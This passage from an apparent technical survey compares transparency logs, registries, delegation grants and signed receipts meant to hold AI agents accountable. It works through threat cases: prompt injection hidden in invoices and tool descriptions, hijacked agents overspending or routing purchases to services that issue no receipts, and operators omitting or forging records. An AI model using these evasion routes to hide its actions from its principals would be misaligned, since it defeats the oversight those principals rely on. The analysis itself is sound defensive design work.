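Registering an agent requires only a transaction fee, and proof that the owner controls a web domain is optional. One person can therefore register thousands of tokens that lead to empty files or dead addresses. Registered agents are counted by token, so finding out how many are real would require contacting the listed addresses and checking which ones work.

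### Other logs of agent identities

In Hood's AGTP log, each platform signs and logs the identities it creates. When the platform activates an agent, it signs a founding document called the Agent Genesis. The document's hash becomes the agent's permanent identifier, which the agent sends with every request. Any change to the document would produce a different identifier. The platform never reissues the document, so the identifier stays the same when the agent's software or certificate changes.

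Hood's log does not have to accept an event for a new version of the software, although a platform may register further event types. Logging is also only one of three equivalent ways for an AGTP agent to reach the highest level of trust, so an unlogged agent can rank as high as a logged one.

*The Agent Record* (2026), a draft from a registry called 1f916, gives each agent its own event log. It lists its author only as "Maintainer". The log records when an agent adopts, replaces or revokes a key, so anyone can tell whether a signature came before or after the revocation. If a key is stolen, however, the thief's signatures look the same as the agent's until the key is revoked. The registry must also record who holds each key, such as the agent itself, its platform or a household, because a signature means less if the platform can produce it without the agent.

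The draft extends its treatment of identity to an agent's memory. An agent that saves notes between sessions can record their hash in the log and check at the start of the next session that the notes still match. This would reveal whether anyone, including the agent's operator, had edited the notes, but not whether they were true when the agent wrote them.

The maintainer reports that the registry serves more than 600 agents. Nobody outside the project has yet built a verifier from the specification alone, which the project requires before it will call version 0.1 finished. Two outside reviewers examined the project's own verifier, and each found a case in which it checked a signature with a key supplied by the file being tested, so a forger could have signed a fabricated history with a new key and sent both. The maintainer then found the same fault in the default way of running the verifier.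 A separate fault would have let anyone forge inclusion and consistency proofs for logs of more than about 4.3 billion entries. The hashes and signatures themselves were sound, and the maintainer fixed the faults in the verifier and published the cases that exposed them.

Anyone can put a well-known developer's handle on an A2A agent card. Foxbook, an open-source project, logs handles whose owners have proved control of a GitHub account or, for a stronger level of verification, a domain and the agent's address. A client can check a card against the log and get one of four results: verified, unverified, a handle that does not match the log, or a proof that is out of date. The project advises clients to refuse unverified and mismatched handles and to decide for themselves about out-of-date proofs.

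In May 2026, the Foxbook log was running and anyone could fetch its checkpoints and proofs. The project's page opens with a checking function, but the package containing it was not yet available to install. The published speeds come from single test runs.

The table compares all seven designs. Where the last column refers to proofs, detection depends on someone having kept an earlier checkpoint.

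| Design | What it records | Who can create an entry | Can outsiders detect a rewritten history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | An agent's versions, certificates and status | Whoever controls the domain, through a registration authority | Yes, with the log's proofs |
| MCP Registry | Names, versions and locations of tool servers | Whoever controls the GitHub account or domain | No |
| Signed A2A card | The agent's current description | Whoever holds the signing key | No, because a card has no history |
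| ERC-8004 | A token and a link to a description | Anyone who pays the fee | Yes for the token and link, but for the description only if the link contains its hash |
| AGTP log | An agent's creation and status | The platform that created the agent | Yes, with the log's proofs |
| *The Agent Record* | Keys, memory hashes and claims about other agents | Whoever holds the agent's key or registry login | Yes, with the log's proofs |
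| Foxbook | Handles and their revocation | Whoever controls the GitHub account or domain | Yes, with the log's proofs |

### A look-alike domain with a valid certificate

Courtney and colleagues open with a payment agent instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. The payment agent can't tell the attacker from the supplier, because the certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain.

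ANS registration relies on the same proof, so the attacker can register an agent at the look-alike domain, pass the domain check, receive both certificates and appear in the log. The payment agent could then carry out the Gold check and still send the money to the attacker. The log entry would be accurate, because the attacker controls that domain.

If payers insisted on Gold, the attacker would have to leave a dated public entry, and the real supplier could search the log for names similar to its own. This is a small gain because the supplier can already find the domain in the Certificate Transparency logs, where Chrome's rules require issuers on its list to record the attacker's ordinary server certificate. The ANS entry would add that the domain hosts an agent.

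A link to a legally registered company would help more. ANS allows one through a certificate that names the organisation or through a Legal Entity Identifier, but both are optional. Legal Entity Identifiers are public, so an attacker could copy the real supplier's into its application. The draft mentions a separate process for checking an organisation's identity, "when applicable", but doesn't describe the steps. If the authority accepted the copied identifier unchecked, the impostor might benefit from the supplier's reputation, because reputation services may combine the records of all agents that share an identifier. For now, the payment agent is safer comparing the domain with the one in the supplier's contract, a check that requires no log.

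The other designs also miss look-alike names. The MCP Registry tests for control of a domain, which the owner of a look-alike domain has. Foxbook would catch a fake card that uses the supplier's own handle, but not one that uses a new, similar handle.

### A supplier that changes its model without registering a new version

Courtney and colleagues also describe the case of a supplier that quietly replaces its agent's model after the agent passes a security audit. The certificate stays valid and the agent keeps the same address, but it is no longer the agent the auditors examined.

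ANS requires a new version number for every change, and a supplier that follows this rule creates a public entry, but nothing enforces it. The registration authority receives a version number and perhaps a card, but never the model or the code, so it cannot compare them. After an undeclared change, all three checks would still succeed. Courtney and colleagues claim only that ANS proves which version the agent operator declared, and when.

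An agent's supplier may not know when the agent's model has changed. Many agents send their requests to a model that another company hosts, and that company may update the model without changing its name.

The log is still of some use if the change is discovered another way, such as through an employee or a later audit. It then shows that the supplier registered no new version after the date of the change, which could support a claim that the supplier broke its promise to the auditors. Exposing the change directly would require the server to prove what it is running. Courtney and colleagues list two possible methods as future work: special hardware that signs a statement of the code it has loaded, and a cryptographic proof about the computation itself.

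The AGTP log would not record the change, even if the supplier were honest, unless its platform had added an event type for new software. ERC-8004's token and link and the signed A2A card would all stay the same.

### A tool server that changes behind an unchanged listing

Suppose the purchasing agent looks up steel prices through an MCP server, and the company that runs the server starts passing the manufacturer's queries to a competitor. The tool's name, address and description stay the same, and every hash and signature on the listing still matches, so none of the registries detects the change.

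Registries can help detect changes to a tool's description. An AI model reads this description to decide how to use the tool, so a dishonest server can hide instructions there. In ANS, a company may publish a card with hashes of its interface descriptions, and the authority records the card's hash in the log. Independent monitors can fetch the live descriptions and report any mismatch. But the card is optional, so a company that planned to change its descriptions could leave it out.

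If the MCP Registry lists a tool as a downloadable package, the manufacturer can keep using the version it has tested, and the server company cannot change that copy remotely. If the listing gives only a web address, the manufacturer uses whatever code the company is running at the time, and the listing's version number does not commit the company to keep running the same code.

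## Logging grants of authority instead of every action

An identity entry can show a supplier which company runs an agent, but not what the agent may do. Some designs would log the principal's grant of authority and keep individual actions out of public view. The public might then see the manufacturer's $50,000 spending limit but not what it buys. The log would also be far smaller than one that recorded every action.

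### How much smaller the log would be

Assume that a million agents each make 200 calls a day to outside tools and services, and that an entry takes 467 bytes, about the size of a small action receipt. If the log holds every call, it grows each day by

1,000,000 × 200 × 467 bytes = 93.4 billion bytes, or about 93 GB.

If each agent needs one new grant a day, the log grows by

1,000,000 × 467 bytes = 467 million bytes, or just under 0.5 GB.

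A real grant would probably be larger than an action receipt, but even at 2,000 bytes each, the grants would add only 2 GB a day. In less than four months, the log of every call would outgrow the databases of 7 to 10 terabytes that made Let's Encrypt's older certificate logs expensive.

A small log is also easier to read in full. If each grant takes 467 bytes, a supplier that copied every new entry would download about 0.3 MB a minute, compared with 65 MB a minute for a log of every call.

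The amount of storage saved depends on how many actions each grant covers. The log grows by 11 GB a day with hourly grants, and issuing a separate grant for every call saves no storage.

### What the user signs in the Delegation Receipt Protocol

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), an individual draft that expires on 15 December 2026, proposes a logged grant that covers many actions. It aims to protect people from the companies that run agents for them. Suppose the manufacturer pays a software firm to run its purchasing agent, making the firm the agent operator. The firm writes the agent's instructions, and in a dispute its records may be the only evidence of what the manufacturer agreed to.

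The protocol has four steps before the agent starts work:

1. The software firm shows the manufacturer the instructions it intends to give the agent, with a proposed list of permissions and a time window.
2. The manufacturer reviews them and signs the grant with its own private key, which the firm doesn't hold.
3. The signed grant goes to an append-only log, which returns a timestamp and an inclusion proof.
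4. Once the proof arrives, the agent may act.

Nelson calls the signed grant a delegation receipt. Its main contents are:

- the scope, a list of permitted and forbidden actions, each written as an operation and a resource, such as "write" and "calendar". Anything not on the permitted list is forbidden;
- the boundaries, which are prohibitions that no later instruction from the agent operator can lift;
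- the time window;
- a hash of the agent operator's instructions, so that any later change to them shows up as a mismatch;
- optionally, a hash of the model state, which covers the model's name and version, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and its configuration.

The model hash only partly guards against a supplier quietly replacing its agent's model. It covers the model's name and version number, not the model itself, so if a provider changed the model but kept both labels, the change would go unnoticed. The definition also looks circular; the model hash includes the hash of the grant, which itself covers the model hash, so neither can be computed first.

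Nelson lists the hash of the grant, but not the grant itself, among the required fields of a log entry, yet elsewhere assumes that the whole grant is public. If the log holds only hashes, a reader can confirm a grant that somebody presents but cannot find out what other agents are authorized to do.

### How an action is checked against the grant

Before each action, the agent runs up to 15 checks. It first verifies that nobody has revoked the grant, then that the signature is valid, the time window is open, the scope permits the action and no boundary forbids it. It also compares the hash of its current instructions with the one in the grant. If a check fails, the agent must stop and record the failure. It may then ask the user to sign a separate grant for that one action. This grant must also be in the log before the agent proceeds.

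The example grant in the draft fails these checks. It lets an agent write to a calendar, but its boundaries forbid all writing, so the agent couldn't add the entries the user wants.

The draft has the agent perform these checks, rather than the service it deals with. A supplier that had the grant could check its signature, dates, scope and revocation, but not the agent's instructions or model, which are inside the software firm's systems. The firm whose conduct the grant is meant to limit therefore runs the software that enforces the limits. Nelson acknowledges that a compromised agent could pass the checks and then ignore them. He proposes running the agent in protected hardware and having the computer's operating system block forbidden actions. The existing software is an alpha prototype that simulates the protected hardware.

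In his first version, from April 2026, Nelson claimed that the design removed the agent operator as a trusted third party. By June he claimed only that it reduced reliance on the operator, which is closer to what the design can do.

The protocol still requires the agent to record every action and refusal in a chain of hashed entries. These entries can stay private, and Nelson recommends sending only their summary hashes to an independently monitored log. The 93 GB a day would still exist, spread across the agent operators' storage. Each action entry also needs a timestamp from an outside authority, which for a million agents means about 2,300 requests a second.

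### Permits and approvals for single actions

Two other drafts record authority one action at a time, which makes the record more precise but loses most or all of the reduction in log volume.

Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, defines a permit as a record of a decision to allow, deny or challenge one request. The company whose software makes the decision signs the permit, which contains a hash of the request. After sending an approved request, the company signs a second record with a hash of what it sent. If the hashes differ, the request recorded as sent is not the one recorded as approved.

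In the existing software, however, the second record copies its hash from the permit, so the two would match even if something else had been sent. A separate check at the moment of sending guards against this, but an outsider has to trust that it ran. The software also doesn't yet produce records in the SCITT format.

At two 467-byte records per call, the million agents would produce about 187 GB a day. The signing company may run the log itself. The log is a chain in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so to check an entry, a reader has to recompute the hash of every entry between it and a signed checkpoint. Over a million entries, that could take a million hashes, while a Merkle proof needs 20.

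*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) reserves signatures for rare, serious actions. In the draft's example, an agent asks to release a $2.4 million wire transfer. The company's policy calls for two approvers, each of whom signs that exact transfer, ideally with a key on a device that requires a fingerprint or PIN. They have 15 minutes, and the approval can be used only once. The finished receipt contains its own inclusion proof and checkpoint, so a bank can check it without contacting the log.

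In the strongest of Schrock's three arrangements, the system that carries out the action, such as the bank's payment system, does not act without valid approvals. In the weakest, the action goes ahead regardless and the receipts serve only as evidence. The two protocols can also work together, so that a logged grant covers routine purchases and a named person approves large ones.

Schrock warns that approvers who see too many requests will stop reading them, and suggests measuring how quickly they sign. He thinks the most serious risk is that the screen shows the approver one action while the device signs another.

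### Payment mandates without a public log

Payment companies are developing signed grants that no public log records. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), these are called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked payment mandate for the money, each with a receipt. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* gives an example from the first version, in which a shopper tells an agent to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The shopper signs the price limit, timing and other conditions in advance, and the agent buys the tickets when it finds a match.

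The mandates travel with the transaction, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* explains, and can serve as evidence in a dispute. A log would let shoppers discover mandates forged in their names, but forged payments already appear on their statements. The case for a log is stronger for forgeries that appear on no statement, such as a forged permission to read a company's files.

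Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in April 2026. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing it. Mastercard contributed a related design, Verifiable Intent, which it describes as a shared record for "the entire payments ecosystem", a smaller audience than the public. AP2 is still a pre-release version, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. AP2 mandates can be carried in UCP, a shopping protocol, but they apply there only when both the business and the platform declare support.

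| Record | What one record covers | Who signs | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation receipt | Every action within a scope and time window | The user | An append-only log, before the agent starts |
| Permit | One request | The company whose software decides on it | A log that the same company may run |
| EP authorization receipt | One high-risk action | One or more named people | A log, with the proof inside the receipt |
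| AP2 mandate | One purchase, or the conditions for it | The shopper, or the agent under the shopper's conditions | The parties to the transaction |

### Learning of a revocation in time

If the manufacturer discovers that somebody has hijacked its purchasing agent, under Nelson's protocol it signs a revocation and publishes it in the same log as the grant. The software that checks grants should look for new revocations every 60 seconds. If it relies on a saved copy of the revocation list, the copy may by default be up to an hour old. After that, the software must refuse every action until it can update the list. A hijacked agent could therefore keep buying for up to an hour after the revocation.

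A Merkle tree offers no short proof that an entry is missing. To be sure that no revocation exists, a supplier has to read every new entry or trust someone else's index. The small size of a grant log helps most here because there are fewer entries to read.

A revocation can also be published without anyone acting on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested a system with eight gateways, the programs that decide whether an agent may use a tool. Two servers received revocations, and each passed them to four gateways. When the researchers blocked the connection between one server and its gateways, that server acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways never received it. Of 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 took effect, and the result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two separate installations.

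The figure of 112 is the number of calls the researchers assigned to the cut-off gateways, so it does not measure how often such failures occur in practice. The experiment does show that neither an acknowledgement nor a stored copy proves that access has ended. Liu and colleagues would count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed the block and a separate check finds that no forbidden call took effect. A log entry is evidence only that the principal issued the revocation, which is the first step.

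The one-hour limit would eventually have stopped the cut-off gateways, because they could not have updated their lists. It would also stop every honest agent whenever the log was unreachable for more than an hour. Shorter grants are a simpler way to limit the damage, because a grant that lasts a day expires whether or not the revocation arrives. However, they make the log larger.

Offline checks are weaker still. Nelson allows software to skip the revocation check when offline, unless the user has forbidden this in the grant. Schrock notes that a receipt still passes offline checks after the approver's key has been revoked, and bars implementers from calling such a receipt "currently valid".

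### Passing authority to another agent

If the purchasing agent delegates part of its work to two other agents, one for brackets and one for bolts, each receives a grant that refers to the original under Nelson's rules. Each new grant must permit strictly less than the original, keep all its prohibitions and fall within its dates. By default, authority can pass through at most three levels before the user has to sign again.

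Under the rules, each new grant is checked against its parent, but not against other grants issued under the same parent. The bracket buyer and the bolt buyer could each receive a $50,000 limit. Each grant would be narrower than the original because it covers only one product, but together the two agents could spend $100,000.

The draft also has a flaw that a public log would make worse. The purchasing agent is supposed to sign the link between the original grant and the new one. The checking procedure tests this signature only if it is present, and it uses the user's key from the original grant instead of the agent's key. An honest agent's signature would therefore fail, but a stranger who found the manufacturer's grant in the log could write a narrower grant for their own agent, leave out the link signature and pass every listed check.

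When the user revokes the original grant, they choose whether the revocation extends to the other two agents. If it doesn't, those agents' grants stay valid until they expire or the user revokes them too.

The other drafts treat onward delegation in similar ways:

- Munoz requires each new permit to carry enough information for an outsider to check that it is no broader than its parent. The published comparison rules cover only some of the limits that the company's software enforces, so an outsider can check only those.
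- Schrock limits a delegate to whatever both the delegation and the original approver's authority allow, but his software doesn't yet implement this.
- An individual IETF draft on "actor receipts" puts a signed record of each step inside the access token that an agent presents, with no public log.

### Broad grants, harmful actions and second grants

A grant that permits every operation on every resource can be genuine, but logging it does not limit what the agent can do. Nelson expects people to sign such grants because narrow ones keep interrupting the agent until frustrated users widen them. He proposes first running the agent in a sandbox, where it works with invented data and cannot affect anything real. The software records what the agent tries to do, drafts a scope for the grant, and flags risky operations such as payments and deletions. The user then edits the draft and signs it.

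This should produce narrower grants, but a trial run shows only what the agent did with the invented data. The draft also includes a mode that approves the scope automatically, so people using it would be signing whatever the agent happened to do.

An action can also do harm while staying within a narrow grant. The purchasing agent might pay three times the market price for brackets, or pay a fraudster because of instructions hidden in an invoice, an attack known as prompt injection. Nelson lets the user restrict whose instructions the agent may follow, but the check depends on the agent's software correctly reporting where an instruction came from.

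The protocol also has a trust score that starts at 100 and falls as the software detects suspicious events. At the default settings, each detected prompt injection lowers the score by 0.8 points, and all actions stop only when it falls below 10. That takes 113 detected injections in a short session, although a single suspicious action can require the user's approval.

A second, unlogged grant can defeat the log. The manufacturer could log a grant for $50,000 and privately sign another for $500,000. A supplier that accepts only logged grants would refuse the second, but one that accepts any valid signature would not, so the protection depends on suppliers requiring logged grants. If the manufacturer logs both grants under different keys, a reader may not realise that both keys belong to the same company. An agent that has a card number or a password may not need a grant at all.

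### Five purchases under one $50,000 grant

Suppose the log contains the manufacturer's $50,000 grant, and the agent buys from five sellers before it expires.

| Seller | Purchase | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Bolts | $9,000 | $21,000 |
| Sheet steel | $15,000 | $36,000 |
| Paint | $8,000 | $44,000 |
| Tools | $11,000 | $55,000 |

Each seller finds the grant in the log, confirms that nobody has revoked it and sees that the price is below $50,000. The last sale takes the agent $5,000 over the limit, but no seller can tell, because each knows only about its own sale. The log's only entry, the grant, is correct throughout. Nelson's protocol would not catch the excess either. Its grants can carry extra conditions on an action, but the draft defines neither a spending limit nor a running total.

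Sellers could detect the excess if the log also held a spending record for each purchase, giving the amount and the hash of the grant. Before accepting an order, a seller would submit this record, wait for the log to include it, and add up all the records under the same grant, up to and including its own. Because the log keeps its entries in a fixed order, all sellers would agree on the total at any given record, even for simultaneous sales. The tool seller would get a total of $55,000 and refuse the order, and everyone would treat its record as void, leaving the agent $6,000 to spend.

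If each agent made five purchases a day, the spending records would add about 2.3 GB, far less than a log of every call. But the spending total would be accurate only if every seller took part. The records would also make the manufacturer's purchases public, which a log of grants was meant to avoid.

The manufacturer could instead divide the limit in advance, with five grants of $10,000 that each name one seller. Each seller could then enforce its own share using only the log of grants. But the agent could not buy $15,000 of steel from one seller, or anything from a seller that the manufacturer hadn't thought of.

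A bank could also keep track of the total without a public log if all the payments came from one account with a $50,000 limit. It would refuse the fifth payment. But if the sellers ship on 30 days' credit, the agent could order $55,000 of goods before the bank saw the first payment.

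## Receipts signed by the party an agent deals with

A logged grant shows what the manufacturer's agent may do, but the record of what it actually did today usually comes from the agent's own software. Products such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect traces from inside the agent's process and show them to its owner. The traces include prompts and reasoning, so they help with debugging, but they are weak evidence in a dispute.

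Suppose again that the manufacturer pays a software firm to run its purchasing agent. If somebody hijacks the agent through instructions hidden in an invoice, the hijacked software also writes the trace. If the firm makes a costly mistake, it can edit the trace before the manufacturer sees it. Zhang's PunkGo moved the log to the owner's machine, which doesn't help when the agent runs on the firm's servers.

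*Notarized Agents*, by the independent researcher Juan Figuera, argues that whoever records an action should be separate from whoever performs it, as a notary is. It also cites Apple's Find My network, in which other people's passing iPhones report an AirTag's location because the AirTag has no internet connection.

Sending the agent's own record to a public log does not solve this problem, because the firm can still log a false account or omit a purchase. The reliability of a record depends largely on who signs it.

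### Receipts signed on the agent's side

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that the agent operator sign a record of every "material action", such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data. An independent custodian would run the log, which would not be public. Each record would carry a sequence number and the hash of the previous record, and the custodian must reject a record if either is wrong.

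Emirdag treats a gap in the numbers as evidence that somebody suppressed a record. This works if the record disappears after the firm has numbered it and later ones. If the firm never records a purchase, the next purchase gets the number it would have had, and no gap appears. Emirdag concedes that the agent operator and the custodian could together fabricate or delete records without readers noticing. The draft expired on 15 October 2026.

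*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) uses a similar chain and explains more fully what it cannot show. Receipts are numbered from zero, and a verifier must reject a chain with any missing from the beginning or the middle. But the verifier cannot tell from the chain alone whether receipts are missing from the end. In the earlier example of five purchases under a $50,000 grant, the firm could withhold the receipt for the $11,000 tool order that broke the limit, and the first four receipts, which total $44,000, would still pass.

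A signed checkpoint covering the fifth receipt would expose the omission, but the firm can withhold the checkpoint too. Registration in an outside SCITT log would help, but Toraman's software does not yet produce all the fields such a log requires. Even for an intact chain, Toraman claims only that the records are signed and unaltered.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines ACTA, a format for recording decisions. A gateway between the agent and its tools applies a company's policy and signs a receipt for each call it allows or refuses. In June, Farley listed 11 implementations that together had more than 10,000 downloads a month, although the list includes a verifier, a policy engine and a public log. Download counts do not show how many companies rely on the receipts. The list also includes a proof of concept that submits receipts to Rekor,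 the public log of the software-signing project Sigstore. Logging a receipt there would stop the signer from backdating it.

Farley's August version sets a useful test for independent evidence. Another party must have signed the claim, the reader must get that party's key from somewhere other than the receipt, and the reader must have grounds to believe that the receipt's signer does not control that party. By this test, a purchase record signed only by the software firm is still the firm's own claim, whichever log holds it.

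### Receipts signed by two parties

A second signature helps only if the signer saw the action. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, by the pseudonymous xkumakichi (2026), describes a format in which the agent signs and the party that gave it the task may also sign. For the bracket order, that party is the manufacturer or another of the manufacturer's agents. The supplier signs nothing, so the format works with any service, including one whose operator has never heard of it.

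However, the manufacturer may sign without having seen the result. xkumakichi warns that two signatures do not come from independent observers if one organisation controls both keys, and that separate signers can still collude.

In Signet, a project for MCP tools, the tool server provides the second signature by signing its response with its own key, so the software firm cannot forge it. But according to the documentation for Sello, Figuera's competing protocol, Signet's receipts stay in storage that the agent operator controls. The firm could therefore delete a receipt along with both signatures.

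Logging the order doesn't replace the supplier's signature either. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) argue that neither successful transmission nor a log entry proves that the other side received a message. Their verifier accepts a claim of receipt only if the receiver has signed for it. They tested a prototype on 300 invented healthcare workflows of four messages each, and in a separate test it rejected all 17 faulty cases. The log and its witness had different keys but the same administrator, so the tests did not show whether the two would act independently.

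### How Sello produces a receipt

In Sello, the service that an agent calls is the only party that signs the receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a transparency log. In this case the owner, or principal, is the manufacturer.

The supplier first needs to know which encryption key belongs to the manufacturer. It cannot rely on the agent for this, because a hijacked agent would supply an attacker's key. The manufacturer therefore creates a key pair, keeps the private key and has the public key written into the agent's authorisation token, the signed credential that the agent shows to services. The token issuer's signature covers the public key, so replacing that key would invalidate the token. But the manufacturer has to trust the issuer. If the software firm issued the tokens, it could insert its own key, and the manufacturer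 could not read the receipts.

When the agent orders brackets, the steps are:

1. The supplier verifies the token's signature and takes the manufacturer's public key from it.
2. The supplier fulfils the order or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the time, the outcome ("success", "error" or "denied"), and hashes of the request and the response.
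4. It encrypts the receipt with the manufacturer's public key and signs the encrypted result with its own private key.
5. It sends the result to a log, normally one that the token names, and the log returns an inclusion proof.

Three details stay unencrypted: the identifier of the supplier's key, a hash of the token and the address of the log. They let the manufacturer find the receipt but also let outsiders count how often a token's holder uses each service.

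To retrieve the receipt, the manufacturer hashes its own copy of the token and asks each log it trusts for entries with that hash. It checks that each entry came from the log named in it and that the inclusion proof is valid. It then looks up the supplier's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt. To find every receipt, the manufacturer needs an exact copy of every token the agent has used. If the software firm obtained an extra token without telling the manufacturer, the manufacturer would not know which hash to search for.

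The standard fields don't include the price. If the agent places a $12,000 order but reports it as $9,000, the hash of the reported order won't match the hash in the receipt. The manufacturer learns that the report is false, but needs the supplier's copy of the order to find out the real price. The format allows extra fields, so a supplier could include the price.

Anyone who steals the supplier's signing key can forge its receipts. Once the supplier revokes the key, the manufacturer rejects every receipt logged at or after the revocation. Sello uses the log's time because a thief can write any date inside a receipt. Forgeries logged before the revocation still pass, while a genuine receipt fails if the supplier signed it before the revocation but logged it afterwards. The key registry is currently a signed file, which Figuera calls a stopgap.

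The table compares what a dishonest agent operator could do without help from anyone else.

| Format | Who signs | Where the receipt goes | What the agent operator could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirdag's profile | The agent operator | A log run by an independent custodian | Invent an action or never record one |
| Toraman's profile | The issuer, on the agent's side | A chain, which the issuer may register in a SCITT log | Invent an action or cut off the end of the chain |
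| ACTA | The gateway that allows or refuses the call | The issuer's records, with Rekor as an option | Invent or omit a decision, if it runs the gateway |
| XAIP | The agent and, optionally, whoever gave it the task | The format leaves this open | Omit an action, or invent one with the agent's signature alone |
| Signet | The agent and the tool server | The agent operator's storage | Delete a receipt, but not forge the server's signature |
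| Sello | The service | A public log, in encrypted form | Send the agent to services that issue no receipts |

### The cost of making and checking receipts

Figuera measured the computing time on one Apple M2 laptop that was also running other work. In ten runs of 1,000 receipts each, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order, because it contains only hashes of the request and response. Checking in batches took 0.32 milliseconds per receipt, or about 32 seconds for the 100,000 receipts that 500 agents would produce in a day at 200 calls each.

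Creating a day's receipts for the million agents in the earlier storage estimate would take about 25 hours of processor time, slightly more than one processor core can provide in a day. Computing power is therefore unlikely to limit the protocol.

The test used a mock log inside the same program, so the figures leave out the time needed to send a receipt to a real log. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This avoids the delay, but if the supplier never submits the receipt, the manufacturer has no proof that one was due. In Certificate Transparency, by contrast, a signed timestamp provides evidence if the log operator fails to add a certificate as promised.

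### Genuine receipts and complete sets

If the manufacturer requests its agent's receipts from a log and gets ten, it can check that all ten are genuine. It cannot tell whether the log holds more for the same token, because an inclusion proof shows only that a particular receipt is in the log.

A search can miss receipts even when no one is dishonest. A log may hold a receipt but lack an index for searching by token hash, and Rekor may not support such an index. The manufacturer may search one log when the supplier used another. The log operator may also withhold receipts. Figuera proposes three remedies, but the first version of Sello includes none of them.

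The log operator could sign a statement that its answer includes every matching receipt up to a given log size. The signature wouldn't prove that the answer was complete, but if an omitted receipt later turned up, the manufacturer could use the signed statement as evidence against the operator.

The manufacturer could download the whole log and search it itself, so the log operator could not filter the results. For a million agents, that means downloading the 93 GB a day estimated earlier to find one agent's 93 KB of receipts. A specialised monitor could do this for many owners, but they would then depend on it to report everything it found.

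The supplier could submit receipts to several independent logs, so that no single log operator could hide a receipt. Under Sello's current rules, the supplier would have to sign a separate receipt for each log, because each receipt names its log and the manufacturer must reject one that comes from anywhere else. Sello's rule for removing duplicates would then treat these receipts as one event.

All three remedies apply only to receipts that have reached a log. They do not reveal a purchase for which nobody issued a receipt.

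### Agents that avoid participating services

If a hijacked agent buys from a seller that doesn't use Sello, no receipt will exist. The manufacturer cannot tell from the log whether an agent is idle or does all its business elsewhere. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental limit on what Sello can detect.

Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which the token names a few services that must issue a "heartbeat" receipt every set number of seconds, whether or not the agent calls them. Missing heartbeats would then suggest that somebody was suppressing receipts. The agent operator could block the heartbeats, so Figuera suggests also sending them directly to the owner, which he describes as only a partial fix.

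A more basic weakness is that heartbeats would continue as usual while the agent bought brackets from a seller outside the system, so they would not expose that purchase. They would also greatly enlarge the log. One ordinary receipt every ten seconds for each of a million agents would add about 4 TB a day for every heartbeat service, more than 40 times the volume of the agents' actual calls.

Comparing receipts with the agent's own trace may be more practical. If the supplier's receipt records an order that the trace omits, the manufacturer has good reason to suspect the agent or the software firm. If the trace lists an order that has no receipt, the agent may have invented it, or the supplier may have failed to issue one. Figuera proposes this check as a future extension. The check could catch a hijacked agent that hides its dealings with participating services, but not one that hides only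 its dealings with other services.

### Dishonest services and lost keys

A supplier colluding with the software firm can sign a receipt for an order that never took place. Figuera proposes detecting this by comparing receipts from several services. A real purchase might also produce receipts from a bank and a delivery company, so a supplier's receipt on its own would look suspicious. He presents this as an extra precaution, not a guarantee. The comparison works only if the other services also issue receipts, and many actions, such as reading a customer database, involve only one service.

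The software firm might also set up its own service and register a key for it. Farley's requirement that an independent signer be outside the control of the agent's side matters here too, but a signature alone cannot show that the signer meets it. Even an independent supplier has its own interests and may report success for brackets it never shipped. The manufacturer can at least produce the supplier's signed statement in the dispute.

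A service can also replay a real event by encrypting and signing it again. Sello treats two receipts as one event if they match on the service's key, the token, the type of action, the hashes of the request and response, and the time to the nearest second. But the service writes the time, so it can evade the rule by writing a later one. The rule can also merge two separate, identical calls made within the same second if both returned the same response.

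If the manufacturer loses its private key, it can no longer read any of its past receipts. A thief who copies the key can read all of them, because the encrypted versions remain public. Sello has no recovery mechanism yet. Figuera suggests that services could also encrypt receipts to a regulator's key, so that the regulator could audit them without the owner's help. The regulator could then still read the receipts if the manufacturer lost its key, but so could a thief who copied the regulator's key.

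### Whether any service issues these receipts

In May 2026, *Notarized Agents* reported no adoption by services. Figuera wrote that services had no inherent reason to issue receipts. ACTA and XAIP can start with software on the agent's side, while Sello needs the cooperation of the companies that agents deal with.

Developers can try out Sello with its June JavaScript version, which runs the whole cycle on one computer with a local log and made-up keys. They can add it to an MCP server by wrapping each tool in a short function. That version could not yet verify live proofs from Rekor, the log Figuera chose as his reference, and its system for managing service identities was not ready for production.

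As of November, the latest Sello package for Python was the 16 June release. Its example issues a receipt for an event in a mock calendar. Neither package's page lists a service that issues Sello receipts to customers.

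## Detecting conflicting commitments in a shared log

A supplier's signed receipt can prove to the manufacturer that its order for brackets went through, but not whether the supplier has promised the same brackets to somebody else. Someone has to compare the promises that different buyers hold to find that out.

### Why others have to see a commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a commitment influences another party only if that party can see it. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and no more than $15,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller does best to accept $16,000. If the seller has never heard of the bet, she may keep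 asking for $19,000.

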